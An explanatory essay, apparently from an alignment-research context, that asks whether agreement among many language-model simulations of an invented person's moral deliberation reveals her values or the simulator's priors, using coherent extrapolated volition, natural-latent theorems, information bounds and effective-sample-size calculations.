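# Agreement among simulated deliberations: the person's values or the simulator's priors

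## Simulated reflection and the argument from agreement

In simulated reflection, a generative model, in practice a large language model, writes out how a particular person would think through a question and what they would conclude. A researcher can run the simulation hundreds of times and count how often it reaches the same conclusion. According to the argument from agreement, if nearly every run reaches the same conclusion, that is evidence that the person's own values lead to it. The rival explanation is that the model tends towards that conclusion and would have reached it for almost anyone.

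In an invented case, Ruth, a retired nurse of 61, has given a two-hour interview about her life and filled in several questionnaires. A researcher gives all of this to one language model and asks it to reflect, as Ruth, on whether it is morally permissible to break a promise to someone who has since died if keeping it would hurt someone who is alive. The researcher does this a thousand times, starting afresh each time. In 950 of the resulting texts, Ruth concludes that she may break the promise, and in the other 50 that she may not.

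The *simulator* is the language model with its fixed weights and settings. The *record* is everything the simulator receives about Ruth, and a *persona* is the character it produces from the record. A *run* is one complete deliberation, sampled separately from the others. Several agents may talk within a run, though each of Ruth's runs has only one.

Each run is a draw from a probability distribution set by the simulator and the record together. The probability that simulator s, given record r, ends in conclusion c is p(c | r, s). A count of 950 in 1,000 puts that probability at 95%, with a margin of about 1.4 percentage points either way. The researcher now knows reliably what one model does with one record. Ten thousand more runs would shrink the margin, but they wouldn't show how p(c | r, s) relates to anything Ruth herself would come to endorse.

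### Why anyone would want such runs

Simulated deliberation is appealing partly because it is cheap. Some governments have experimented with "mini-publics", randomly chosen groups of citizens who study a question, debate it and decide. In *A proposal for importing society's values* (2023), Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, estimated that a reasonably representative one costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, far too much if AI systems raise millions of questions about values. He proposed recording real people deliberating, training a language model to imitate each participant given that participant's background, and having copies of the model with different backgrounds debate new questions. By his estimate, a dollar would buy dozens of hours of simulated debate from a cheap model of the time. He intended the simulation to approximate human deliberation on questions people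 cannot get to, while people still made the important decisions.

Another reason is philosophical, and it applies to Ruth alone as much as to a whole society. *Idealizing subjectivism* is the view that something is valuable for a person if, and because, that person would value it after an idealization procedure, such as learning all the relevant facts, hearing the best arguments, or shedding attitudes the person would rather not have. On this view, Ruth's idealized attitudes make a thing valuable for her, rather than just reveal a value it already had. The view explains how people can be wrong about what they should value without positing moral facts that hold regardless of anyone's attitudes. It also gives simulation a use. Ruth can't go through the procedure herself, because she will never have all the facts or a thousand years to think, but a good enough simulator could show where it would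 lead.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) proposes a goal for a very powerful AI based on a similar idea. It starts with a man called Fred, who asks for box A because he believes it holds a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Fred decides on box A, but his "volition", in Yudkowsky's sense, is for box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) extends this to humanity and to much larger changes. It is what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were, and had grown up further in one another's company.

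CEV depends on convergence both within each person and between people. Yudkowsky uses "spread" for unpredictability in extrapolating one person's volition, which can arise when the result depends on chance or on a decision the person has not yet made. He uses "coherence" for strong agreement among many individual volitions that have little spread or self-contradiction, with no strong disagreement opposing it. Both determine whether the AI may act. Where humanity's course is unpredictable, the AI should keep options open. If it is too unpredictable, the AI should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or shut down, rather than guess. The AI needs more agreement to steer the world into one narrow future than to rule one out. A later summary, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, keeps the requirement that the AI act only to the extent that most people, once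 extrapolated, would predictably want the same things.

A count of 950 out of 1,000 measures how much a machine's output varies. Spread in Yudkowsky's sense belongs to the extrapolation of Fred, so the count measures it only if the machine is really extrapolating Fred. To anyone who comes to simulation from this direction, though, the count looks like low spread, and therefore like permission to go ahead. Yudkowsky wrote that calling a process volition-extrapolating does not make it so, and he imagined one that replaces Fred with a potted plant and decodes the waving of its leaves. In a steady wind, that process would give the same answer on every run without extrapolating Fred's volition.

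There are few outside checks on simulated reflection. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) objects to CEV on this ground. CEV's standard of correctness is still what humanity would want, so applying it means solving the whole extrapolation problem, whereas an AI's accuracy and competence can be tested externally today. Someone who cannot compare a simulated conclusion with the real one will naturally compare simulated conclusions with each other instead.

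### How a language model plays a person

A generative model learns the statistical patterns in a set of examples and produces new, similar examples. A language model does this with text. Given some text, it computes a probability for every possible next word or fragment of a word, draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The model's weights, the numbers that determine the probabilities, stay the same throughout. Ruth's thousand runs therefore share the same weights, record and question, and differ only in their random draws.

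To make the model speak as Ruth, the researcher usually just puts the record before the question. A typical prompt, from *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation* (2026), instructs Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, to roleplay a person and answer without hedging. It describes the person by attributes such as gender, age, politics, religion, education and income, then adds the person's answers to earlier questions where these exist. The added text changes the probabilities of what the model writes next without changing its weights.

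A run can be short. In *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025), a persona reads a moral dilemma with two possible actions and writes about 250 words of reasoning that should reflect its age, country, social class, ideology and personality traits. It then chooses a point on a five-point scale between the two actions. Ruth's runs are longer versions of this.

Records vary much more than prompts do. Leike thought demographic facts were a poor guide, since people in the same group disagree, and suggested that each participant write a page or two about the experiences and convictions behind their views. Park, Bernstein and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, went much further and simulated over 1,000 real people in the United States from two-hour interviews and survey answers, the kind of record that Ruth has. They used survey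 answers and behavioral experiments to test how faithful the simulations were. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026) reports that agents of this kind, built from interviews with 1,052 people, reproduced participants' answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire, 85% as accurately as the participants reproduced their own answers two weeks later. If Ruth repeated 80 of 100 answers the second time, an agent at that level would match 68. This is good evidence that a rich record affects the output. But it concerns answers that people actually gave, and Ruth wants to know what she would say after reflection that she has not done.

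Her record probably contains nothing about promises to the dead. The simulator has to supply whatever the record leaves out, and it draws on two stages of training to do so. In pretraining, developers train the model to predict the next word across a very large body of text. The model learns how nurses talk, how people argue about promises, and which opinions tend to go with which lives. It also learns stereotypes, which Leike lists among the drawbacks of his plan. In post-training, developers train the model further, on example answers and on ratings of its own answers, until it behaves as a helpful assistant. This makes the kinds of answer that the developers and raters preferred more likely, and it tends to narrow the range of answers. A persona is therefore a character that an assistant plays, and it may keep some of the assistant's habits. The instruction not to hedge looks like an attempt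 to suppress one of them.

The *simulator prior* consists of the conclusions the simulator tends towards regardless of the record, and its standing assumptions about what a given record implies. In Ruth's case, the model might favor the living over the dead for nearly every persona, so a retired banker's record would also have produced a count of about 950. Or it might assume that nurses in particular put the living first. The banker's count would then differ from Ruth's, and the difference would look like sensitivity to her values when it actually came from a generalization about her profession.

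### The argument in steps

People assume the argument from agreement more often than they write it down. The version below is reconstructed from the parts above, with Ruth as the example.

1. Something in Ruth fixes where her reflection on the question would end.
2. Agreement as strong as 950 runs in 1,000 has a common cause.
3. The runs are separate enough for errors of simulation to show up as disagreement among them.
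4. So the common cause is the thing in Ruth that fixes where her reflection would end.

According to Premise 1, Ruth has unobserved dispositions, here called *latent values*, that would at least partly determine what she would endorse after reflection. Idealizing subjectivism can give Ruth definite answers only if she has something like these, though some philosophers doubt that reflection has a determinate endpoint.

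Premise 2 is hard to resist. If each run were a fair coin toss, the count would land within about 32 of 500 in some 95% of experiments, and 950 would practically never occur. Something common to the runs is tilting them. (Work on natural latents, variables that one can read off from each of several observations alone, gives this kind of reasoning a mathematical form.)

The argument depends mostly on premise 3, which treats the runs like repeated measurements. On this reasoning, errors vary between readings, so whatever stays the same across many readings is the quantity being measured. That works for errors that do vary. Ruth's runs certainly contain some, such as an odd opening sentence that sends the rest of the reflection off course, and these may account for part of the 50 dissenting runs. But repeating a measurement doesn't reveal that a thermometer always reads two degrees too high.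 Similarly, a bias in the model's weights is fully present in all thousand runs, so it doesn't produce disagreement among them.

Someone who attributes the agreement to the simulator's prior can accept premise 1. They can also accept premise 2, because the prior is itself a common cause. But they deny premise 3, and without it 4 doesn't follow, because the runs have at least two things in common and the argument has ruled out neither.

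A comment on the forum post *Alignment: "Do what I would have wanted you to do"* raises a related worry about asking a language model for things that nobody has yet produced. The post proposes that an AI do what its user would have wanted, which another commenter describes as CEV for a single person, without the coherence. The worry is that if the internet contains only made-up versions of some text, a model that predicts text well will predict a made-up version. In Ruth's case, there are no genuine reports of what people concluded after ideal reflection, but there are plenty of essays, novels and advice columns in which someone agonizes over a promise and then resolves the matter. The runs might agree because such pieces usually end the same way.

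The conclusion may still be true, since Ruth may hold the view that the model leans towards. If almost everyone would come to hold that view on reflection, a model that attributes it to everyone would be right about nearly all of them, including her. But we would have learned nothing about Ruth from her thousand runs that we couldn't have said without reading her record.

### Where agreement can come from

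The argument needs the agreement to come from the record, and the record can produce agreement in more than one way. Suppose Ruth told the interviewer that she broke a promise to her late mother for her brother's sake. The simulator then has little left to extrapolate, and 950 runs essentially repeat her own answer. If the interview contains only scattered signs of how she weighs loyalty against harm, agreement would be more interesting, but it would also depend more on the simulator's assumptions about what those signs mean. The record also has its own errors. If Ruth gave the interview in the week after a funeral, every run would start from the same untypical answers. More runs cannot average out this error, just as they cannot average out a bias in the simulator's weights.

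The simulator prior, in both its forms, is the second source.

The third is conformity, which arises only when several agents hear one another within a run. There are good reasons to let them do so. Yudkowsky did not want to extrapolate the person you would become alone in a padded cell, and Leike expected discussion to matter because it shows participants which compromises are feasible. But agents that read each other's turns may also just go along with the others. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) uses a design that can detect this. In one condition, agents discuss a moral scenario and then each give a private rating, and in the other, each agent reflects on the scenario alone.

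Separate runs do not exchange information, so conformity cannot by itself explain why a thousand of them agree. But conformity within each run can amplify a moderate lean. Suppose each run contains fifteen agents, each agent independently starts with a 70% chance of favoring the broken promise, and the group always adopts the view of its initial majority. Then 95% of the runs, or 950 out of 1,000, end in favor. The initial lean still has to come from the record or the simulator.

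In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026), agents with citizens' personas debated policy and often revised their positions. The study then repeated the exercise as "sealed monologues", in which no agent saw another's turn. In five of the six models, the average final mix of opinions was nearly the same as with discussion. Much of the apparent persuasion evidently did not depend on agents seeing each other's arguments. Because these are averages, individual groups could still have ended up with different opinions with and without discussion, but in most of the models conformity does not explain the overall outcome.

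*Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) suggests the same conclusion by a different method. In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, a standard account of social influence, each agent repeatedly averages the others' opinions with its own starting opinion, so no agent's opinion can leave the range of the group's starting opinions. In some families of language model, however, the weight agents placed on the answer marked as correct did leave that range. The study attributes this to a hidden anchor, a position other than the agent's initial opinion that keeps pulling the agent toward it. Because the agents' weight on the marked answer is what changed, the anchor may partly reflect knowledge they had not expressed at first. Ruth's question has no answer marked as correct, so a similar pull there would be much harder to interpret.

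## What redundancy across runs proves

Premise 2 of the argument from agreement, that a count like 950 in 1,000 has a common cause, has an exact counterpart in probability theory. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when one agent can be sure that a concept in its model of the world translates into another agent's model. Their answer uses two conditions, mediation and redundancy, and a theorem connecting them. The paper doesn't discuss simulated people, but the theorem applies to any set of observations, including Ruth's thousand runs. It fully supports premise 2 but doesn't help show that the common cause is Ruth's values.

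### Mediation, redundancy and natural latents

Both conditions use entropy, written H, which measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has 1 bit of entropy, a toss that comes up heads 95% of the time has 0.286 bits, and a known outcome has 0. H(A | B) is the average uncertainty about A that remains after learning B. The mutual information I(A; B) is how much learning B reduces uncertainty about A on average, H(A) − H(A | B).

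A latent variable Λ, meaning one that nobody observes directly, *mediates* between observations X₁, ..., Xₙ if the observations are independent given its value:

P(X₁, ..., Xₙ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × ... × P(Xₙ | Λ)

Repeated rolls of a die with unknown bias are an example. Early rolls help predict later ones only because they reveal the bias, so they don't help someone who already knows it. If the condition holds only roughly, the mediation error is the mismatch between the true distribution and the one that exact independence would give, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. With two observations, this reduces to I(X₁; X₂ | Λ), the number of bits that one observation still gives about the other once Λ is known.

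A variable Λ′ is *redundant* across the observations if each one alone determines it, so that H(Λ′ | Xᵢ) = 0 for every i. It is redundant to within e bits if H(Λ′ | Xᵢ) is at most e for every i. In Wentworth and Lorell's example, a photograph of a bicycle is cut into small patches, and anyone could tell the bicycle's color from any one of them.

A *natural latent* satisfies both conditions. In a gas at equilibrium, a thermometer in any sizable chunk gives the same temperature, so the temperature is redundant across chunks. Given the temperature, the detailed state of one chunk gives practically no information about that of a distant one, so the temperature also mediates between chunks.

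According to the theorem, a mediator determines any redundant variable. If Λ mediates between the observations and Λ′ is redundant across them, then anyone who knows Λ can work out Λ′. For two observations, with mediation error m and redundancy error e, the approximate version is

H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ m + 2e

Intuitively, X₁ and X₂ can share information only through Λ. Since Λ′ can be worked out from either one alone, it is shared information and must be contained in Λ. When these conditions hold only approximately, the errors add. Once Λ is known, learning X₁ leaves at most e bits of uncertainty about Λ′. It also removes at most m + e bits, because X₂ determines Λ′ to within e bits and X₁ shares at most m bits with X₂ given Λ.

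Wentworth and Lorell work through an example with a coin. Carol has a coin of unknown bias and considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and takes the median, which is simply whichever side came up more often. Then she flips it another 1,000 times and takes the median again. The flips are independent given the bias, so the mediation error is zero. The median of the first batch is nearly redundant, since the second batch almost always has the same one. The exception is a coin close to fair. A thousand flips pin down the bias to within about 0.03 on either side, so the median is in doubt mainly when the bias lies within 0.03 of one half. That has a prior probability of about 0.06, and within that range the median has roughly a full bit of entropy, which suggests an error of about 0.06 bits. The exact calculation gives 0.058. By the theorem, then, the bias determines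 the median to within 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. (The bound can be halved. Carol computes the median from the first batch, so its redundancy error with respect to that batch is zero, and only one of the two terms is left.)

### Runs as coin flips

Each of Ruth's runs is a draw from p(c | r, s), which depends on her record r and the simulator s. Once r and s are fixed, one run carries no information about another. The pair of record and simulator is therefore an exact mediator, provided that the researcher really does sample each run separately and that the model stays the same throughout. (If the provider updates the model halfway through, s has to include the version.)

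The theorem proves premise 2. Anything that every run reveals is a function of the pair (r, s), and so is anything that every batch of runs reveals. If the researcher splits the thousand runs into two batches of 500 and both have the same majority, the common cause of that agreement lies in the pair.

But "a function of the pair" can ignore one of its members. If a simulator reaches the same conclusion for every retired nurse, banker and plumber, that conclusion depends on s alone, and it satisfies the theorem just as well as one the simulator worked out from Ruth's interview. In Carol's terms, p(c | r, s) is the bias of the coin and the majority conclusion is the median. Her flips show which way the coin leans, but not whether the mint cast it unevenly or a previous owner bent it.

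Applying the theory more carefully doesn't help, because a natural latent leaves out exactly this kind of information. Wentworth and Lorell prove as a corollary that a natural latent is the smallest mediator, meaning that every other mediator contains at least as much information. The full pair (r, s) mediates between Ruth's runs, but it isn't a natural latent, since nobody could reconstruct a two-hour interview and billions of model weights from one short deliberation. The natural latent is the small part of the pair that accounts for the agreement, and it doesn't include how the pair came to have that part.

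Even the lean itself is only partly redundant. *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* (2026) calculates how much a second long series of rolls of one die adds to what the first shows about the die's bias. A second series of the same length doubles the sample and so halves the variance of the estimate, which adds half a bit of information however long the series are. Wentworth and Lorell count a die's bias as an approximate natural latent, and that is right for its leading digits, but there is always a further digit that only more data can settle. For Ruth, each batch of 500 runs shows that the simulator leans heavily towards breaking the promise, but neither batch alone can show whether p(c | r, s) is 0.950 or 0.953. The argument from agreement uses the majority conclusion, which does become redundant.

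### Two simulators with the same agreement

An invented example shows that the sources of agreement can be impossible to tell apart. There are two possible conclusions, "may break the promise" and "may not". Simulator A has a default answer, which it gives with probability 0.95 whatever Ruth's record contains. Simulator B has a 0.95 probability of giving the answer that the record favors. Before any runs, the researcher thinks the two answers are equally likely to be A's default, and equally likely to be the one the record favors.

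Two runs of A agree if both give the default or both depart from it, which has probability 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905. The calculation for B is the same, so its runs also agree 90.5% of the time.

With A, one run gives 0.714 of the one bit there is to learn about the default, leaving 0.286 bits of uncertainty. A second run gives another 0.167 bits. The majority answer of eleven runs differs from the default about six times in a million and leaves about 0.0001 bits of uncertainty. If the researcher takes two batches of eleven, the majority answer in the first batch has a mediation error and a redundancy error of at most about 0.0002 bits each, which makes it a near-perfect natural latent by Wentworth and Lorell's definition. But A never used the record, so if its default has nothing to do with Ruth, the majority answer carries no information about her.

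With B, all of these numbers are the same. In both cases, every run copies a single hidden fair bit with a 5% error rate, so the joint distribution of the conclusions is identical for any number of runs, and no statistic computed from them can distinguish A from B. Real runs also contain reasoning, but reasoning that mentions the record doesn't prove that the simulator used it. A simulator could mention Ruth's years on the ward in every run and arrive at its default anyway.

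B's majority answer does at least carry the information in the record. Suppose the record favors the answer Ruth would reach on reflection in 70% of cases like hers. Then B's majority is right 70% of the time and provides 0.119 bits of information about her answer, while A's is right half the time and provides none. The 90.5% agreement between runs matches neither accuracy, and it would be the same if the record were right in 51% of cases or 99%.

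There is no single measure of how much two such runs have in common. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* (2026) connects redundancy and mediation to two older measures. Gács–Körner common information, a measure of exact redundancy, is the entropy of the largest variable that can be determined with certainty from either observation alone. Wyner's common information is the amount of information in the simplest exact mediator. Mutual information is never less than the first or more than the second. For a bit that two observers see differently 10% of the time, the three quantities are 0 bits (Gács–Körner), 0.531 bits (mutual information) and 0.873 bits (Wyner). At the 9.5% disagreement rate of A and B, the same formulas give 0, 0.547 and 0.880 bits.

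The value is zero because noise destroys exact redundancy. In a related example from *Two classical answers*, an observer sees a shared bit perfectly except that, 1% of the time, an unrelated random bit replaces it. The mutual information drops only from 1 bit to 0.955, but the exactly redundant part drops from 1 bit to zero, because the observer can no longer be certain of the shared bit. Ruth's 50 dissenting runs have the same effect, since anyone who saw only one of the runs ending in "may not" would get the wrong idea of what most runs conclude. Claims about redundancy across deliberations can therefore only be approximate, and they are much better founded for batches than for single runs.

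### The limit set by the record

A short derivation shows that, under certain assumptions, no number of runs can reveal anything about Ruth that was not in her record. Those assumptions should be stated explicitly.

Let V stand for Ruth's latent values, R for her record, S for the simulator and X for all the runs together, however many there are. All of these are uncertain quantities from the researcher's point of view. The derivation assumes that Ruth's values affect the runs only through the record, so that X is independent of V given R and S. It also assumes that the simulator is independent of Ruth's values and record taken together, as it would be if its developers trained it without any access to her. Then:

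1. I(V; X) ≤ I(V; R, S). The runs come from the record and the simulator, and processing can't add information about something outside the process.
2. I(V; R, S) = I(V; R) + I(V; S | R). This is the chain rule for mutual information: a pair of variables reveals what the record reveals by itself, plus whatever the simulator adds for someone who already has the record.
3. I(V; S | R) = 0, because the simulator is independent of Ruth.

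So I(V; X) ≤ I(V; R). The runs carry no more information about Ruth's values than her record does, however many runs there are. Complete knowledge of the simulator wouldn't raise this bound, because step 1 already includes S on the right-hand side.

Simulator B gets most of the way to the limit in one run. Suppose Ruth's record bears on her eventual answer only through the answer it favors, so that it contains 0.119 bits about her answer. One run of B has a 68% chance of matching Ruth and provides 0.096 bits. The other 999 runs can add at most 0.023 bits in total. Over the same thousand runs, the researcher becomes practically certain of how B responds to the record, and could easily mistake this for certainty about Ruth.

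The independence assumption can fail. If Ruth had written a popular blog about nursing, the simulator's training text might include it, and the weights would then hold evidence about her that the interview does not. Leike's plan to train models on recordings of real participants would break the assumption deliberately. In such cases, the limit still holds if the record includes everything of Ruth's that went into training. Choosing a simulator because it suits her record does not break the assumption, because Step 3 needs only that the simulator have no *further* connection with her values once the record is known.

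A subtler exception arises when the simulator has learned something about people in general that the researcher doesn't know. Suppose nine out of ten retired nurses would come to think that Ruth may break the promise, and the simulator has picked this up from its training text, but the researcher is unaware of it. The runs then give the researcher a base rate, which is information about Ruth that the researcher couldn't have got from her record. From the researcher's point of view, the simulator and Ruth's values are not independent, since both depend on how nurses think. The bound is restored if one compares the runs with the record *as read by someone who already knows the relevant facts about people*, since the runs can add nothing to that reading. An accurate simulator prior is therefore informative, though only about people like Ruth.

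Simulation can still be useful despite this limit, because mutual information doesn't account for the effort of working out what the data imply. The product of two large numbers contains no information beyond the numbers themselves, but a calculator is still useful for finding it. Similarly, a two-hour interview may imply a good deal about promises to the dead that a human reader would never work out but a capable simulator might. The value of the exercise then depends on how well the simulator reads the record. A thousand agreeing runs all sample the same reading, so they don't independently confirm it.

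### Why the distribution matters

Mediation and redundancy are properties of a probability distribution, so whether something counts as a natural latent depends on what the researcher is uncertain about. In the extreme case, the researcher knows the record, the simulator, and p(c | r, s). If that probability is 0.95 for the usual answer, two runs agree 90.5% of the time. But seeing the first run doesn't change what the researcher expects from the second, so the mutual information between them is zero despite the high agreement. The usual answer is redundant across runs only in the trivial sense that any known constant is.

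The table extends the binary example to other kinds of uncertainty. There are several type A simulators, split evenly between the two defaults, and all type B simulators read records identically. Across people, half the records favor one answer and half favor the other. Each entry is the mutual information, in bits, between two runs with the same person and simulator.

| What is uncertain | Type A (own default) | Type B (follows the record) |
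|---|---|---|
| Neither: record and simulator both known | 0 | 0 |
| Which person | 0 | 0.547 |
| Which simulator | 0.547 | 0 |
| Both | 0.547 | 0.547 |

The agreement rate is 90.5% in all eight entries. The bottom row describes the situation of a researcher who has only Ruth's record and one model, and doesn't know in advance what the model will do. The runs share a bit, which could come from either Ruth's values or the model's priors.

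The two types differ in the row where only the person is uncertain. A gives everyone the same answer, so someone who already knows its default learns nothing from a first run that would help predict a second. With B, a first run gives evidence of which kind of person the record describes. Agreement among Ruth's runs can therefore be evidence about Ruth only when compared with how the conclusions vary from person to person. Even the 0.547 bits in this row concern B's interpretation of the record, and a stereotype about professions could produce the same figure.

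The row where only the simulator is uncertain is the mirror image. Shared information there is a warning, because the record is the same throughout and the conclusion still depends on which model wrote the deliberation. Zero shared information is only mildly reassuring, since a set of type-A simulators that all happened to have the same default would also produce it. (*A robust natural latent over a mixed distribution is natural* deals with latents that persist as the weights in a mixture of distributions change, which matters for studies that vary people and simulators together.)

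### What natural latents were meant to do

A defender of natural latents could fairly reply that these criticisms fault the theory for not doing something it was never meant to do. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* describes the intended use. Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to everything they might observe, but their models of the world may have nothing in common internally. For example, Alice models a list of numbers as rolls of a biased die, while Bob predicts the same numbers with a large neural network. If the die's bias is a natural latent in Alice's model, then any variable in Bob's network that mediates between the first hundred numbers and the next hundred must encode the bias, perhaps along with other things. If Bob's variable is also a natural latent, then it and the bias can each be computed from the other, at least approximately.

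Wentworth and Lorell prove that, if Alice's latent mediates and the two agents agree on the observables, she can be sure her latent is a function of whatever mediator Bob uses if and only if it is a natural latent. Being a natural latent is necessary because Bob could use either the first or the second observation itself as his mediator. Alice's latent must therefore be a function of each observation, which is the redundancy condition.

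The reply is correct, and it makes the trouble with premise 4 easier to see. Suppose Alice and Bob both study Ruth's runs and expect the same pattern of conclusions. Alice's model contains a variable she calls "Ruth's view of promises", and Bob's contains one he calls "the model's habit". Both variables mediate between batches of runs, and both can be read off from any batch, so by the theorem they are the same variable under two names. Alice and Bob can translate perfectly between their models, but they still disagree about whether they have learned anything about Ruth, because that depends on how the variable relates to things outside the runs. Wentworth and Lorell's setup explicitly allows the two agents to make different predictions about other observables, and Alice and Bob presumably do. If someone fed the same simulator a banker's record, Bob would expect the same answer again, and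 Alice might not.

The theory may have a more modest use in simulating Ruth. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* points out that people value things like friends and trees, which are high-level concepts in their own picture of the world, so an AI needs the right concepts before it can learn someone's values. Natural latents might help establish that a simulator's concept of a promise matches Ruth's, but that wouldn't settle how much weight she gives to promises when keeping them hurts somebody.

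Even the translation guarantee needs closer agreement on predictions than simulators are likely to achieve. The theorems still hold approximately when there are small errors in mediation and redundancy, but *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* shows that they can fail when the two agents' predictions differ slightly. In its counterexample, a channel carries a million-bit message. Alice is almost certain that the output copies the input, Bob is almost certain that it is unrelated noise, and each gives the other about a 1 in 2⁵⁰ chance of being right. Their predictions diverge by only about 50 bits, but Alice's natural latent is the whole message and Bob's is empty. By this standard measure, a simulator could come fairly close to predicting what Ruth does and still be organized around something entirely different. One can object that Alice and Bob were never close in any ordinary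 sense, and the post discusses whether divergence is the wrong measure of closeness.

The theorem can support the argument from agreement if we change the observations. Replace one of the two batches of runs with a deliberation by Ruth herself, and let the uncertainty be over which person is taking part. As long as the simulator is independent of her, her record mediates between the runs and the real deliberation. Her values also mediate between them, provided that no passing influence, such as a recent funeral, affected both the interview and her later thinking. Anything that can be determined from the runs alone and also from Ruth's deliberation alone is then a function of her record and also a function of her values, which is what the argument needs. Simulator A could not pass this test by agreeing with itself, since its default would match only about half the people. The second observation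 is hard to get, because Ruth can think about the promise for an afternoon but will never carry out the deliberation that idealizing subjectivism requires.

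## How much evidence many runs of one model carry

Ruth's record limits what any number of runs can reveal about her, but we need a numerical example to see how much uncertainty a given number of runs leaves. Suppose each run ends in a position on a scale rather than a yes or no. Zero is where the average person would end up after reflecting on the promise, positive numbers favor breaking it, and negative numbers favor keeping it.

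### Value, shared error and run noise

The conclusion of run i is the sum of three parts:

Xᵢ = V + B + Eᵢ

V is the position Ruth herself would reach. B is the *shared error*, which pushes every run of one simulator away from V by the same amount. It includes the simulator's prior, any misreading of the record, and flaws in the record itself, such as an interview given the week after a funeral. Eᵢ is run noise, which varies from run to run.

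All three parts are independent and normally distributed around zero, with invented variances of 1, 1 and 4. With these variances, four fifths of the error in a single run is noise, which repetition can remove.

Before any runs, the researcher knows only how much people differ, so the variance of V is 1. Averaging n runs leaves V and B as they were and divides the variance of the noise by n. The average therefore equals V plus an error with variance 1 + 4/n. With normal distributions, the reciprocals of the variances add:

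1 / Var(V | n runs) = 1 + 1 / (1 + 4/n)

This simplifies to Var(V | n runs) = (n + 4) / (2n + 4). One run reduces the variance from 1 to 0.83, and 100 runs reduce it to 0.51. It never falls below 0.5, because even infinitely many runs would reveal only the sum V + B, not how much of it comes from Ruth.

A researcher who forgot about B would treat the errors as independent and calculate a remaining variance of 0.048 after 100 runs, or a standard deviation of 0.22. The correct standard deviation is 0.71.

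### The effective number of runs

The errors of any two runs share B and nothing else. Each error has variance 5, of which B contributes 1, so the errors have a correlation ρ of 1/5, or 0.2. The average of n errors with this correlation has variance (5/n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ). If the errors were independent, an average of m runs would have variance 5/m. Setting the two equal gives the *effective number of runs*, the number of independent runs that would be as informative as the correlated ones:

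m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

| Runs | Effective number | Variance of V that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 0.58 |
| 100 | 4.8 | 0.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.98 | 0.501 |
| No limit | 5 | 0.5 |

The ceiling is 1/ρ. Sixteen runs already reach an effective number of 4, and the next 984 add less than one more.

Decision analysts face the same problem when they combine the opinions of experts. Clemen and Winkler showed in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (1985) that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?* (1991) is a later note on their result.

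Edward Vul and Harold Pashler, in *Measuring the Crowd Within* (2008), had people guess quantities such as the share of the world's airports that are in the United States, and then guess again. The average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than either guess alone. But an immediate second guess helped only about a tenth as much as a guess from somebody else would have, and a second guess three weeks later helped about a third as much. The delay helps because people forget their first answer and think about the question afresh. A language model already starts afresh on every run, and its weights don't change, so waiting wouldn't help.

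Closer agreement between runs lowers the effective number. If the run noise had a variance of 0.04 instead of 4, the runs would nearly coincide, ρ would be 0.96, and 100 runs would be worth 1.04 independent ones. The researcher would be no worse off, since a single run would already bring the variance down to 0.51 and the other 99 would add almost nothing.

In Ruth's case, 950 of 1,000 runs ended in "may break the promise". Suppose a run ends this way whenever its number is above zero. With a noise variance of 4, a 95% count implies that V + B is about 3.3. V and B have equal variances, so the best guess for each is half the sum, which makes V about 1.6, with a standard deviation of 0.7. The chance that Ruth's V is positive is then 99%. With these variances, the argument from agreement works rather well.

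With a noise variance of 0.04, however, a sum of only 0.33 would produce the same 95% count, and the chance that V is positive would be 59%. A researcher could tell these cases apart from the numbers behind the yes and no answers, but not from a tally of the answers. If the noise variance is 4 again but the variance of the shared error is 9 instead of 1, the chance that V is positive is 64%, and the researcher couldn't detect the larger shared error even from the numbers.

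### Bias and variance in repeated sampling

B shifts every run equally, like the thermometer that always reads two degrees too high. Any measure of agreement depends only on the differences between runs, and B cancels out of those.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, demonstrated this with real models. They wanted to know whether AI systems fail by consistently doing the wrong thing or by behaving erratically, and they split the error of a model into two parts:

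error = bias² + variance

Statisticians traditionally calculate bias and variance by retraining a model several times. Hägele and colleagues instead sampled one fixed model repeatedly on the same question, as the researcher does with Ruth. Bias is then the error of the model's average answer, and variance is the scatter of its answers around that average.

In one experiment they drew 320 answers to each question in GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, from OpenAI's o4-mini. They averaged the answers in groups of up to 32 and compared groups of the same size. As the groups grew, the variance fell in inverse proportion to their size, and the bias didn't change. The variance corresponds to the 4/n in Ruth's example, and the bias corresponds to the 1.

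They needed the correct answers to calculate the bias. For open-ended questions about AI safety, where they had removed the answer options, they reported only how much the answers varied in meaning. Ruth's question also has no known correct answer, so the researcher can measure the scatter of her runs but not their bias.

Across the tasks and models that Hägele and colleagues tested, variance made up a larger share of the error when models reasoned for longer. Ruth's deliberations are long, so perhaps most of their error is noise that averaging would remove. But the rest, the bias that a model repeats from one sample to the next, can still be large enough to matter. In the worked example, noise makes up 80% of a run's error, and the remaining 20% preserves half of the original uncertainty however many runs are averaged. Noise also doesn't always become a larger share of the error as models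 improve. On the easier questions in MMLU, a test of general knowledge, larger models in the Qwen3 family made fewer errors than smaller ones, but a larger share of their remaining error was bias.

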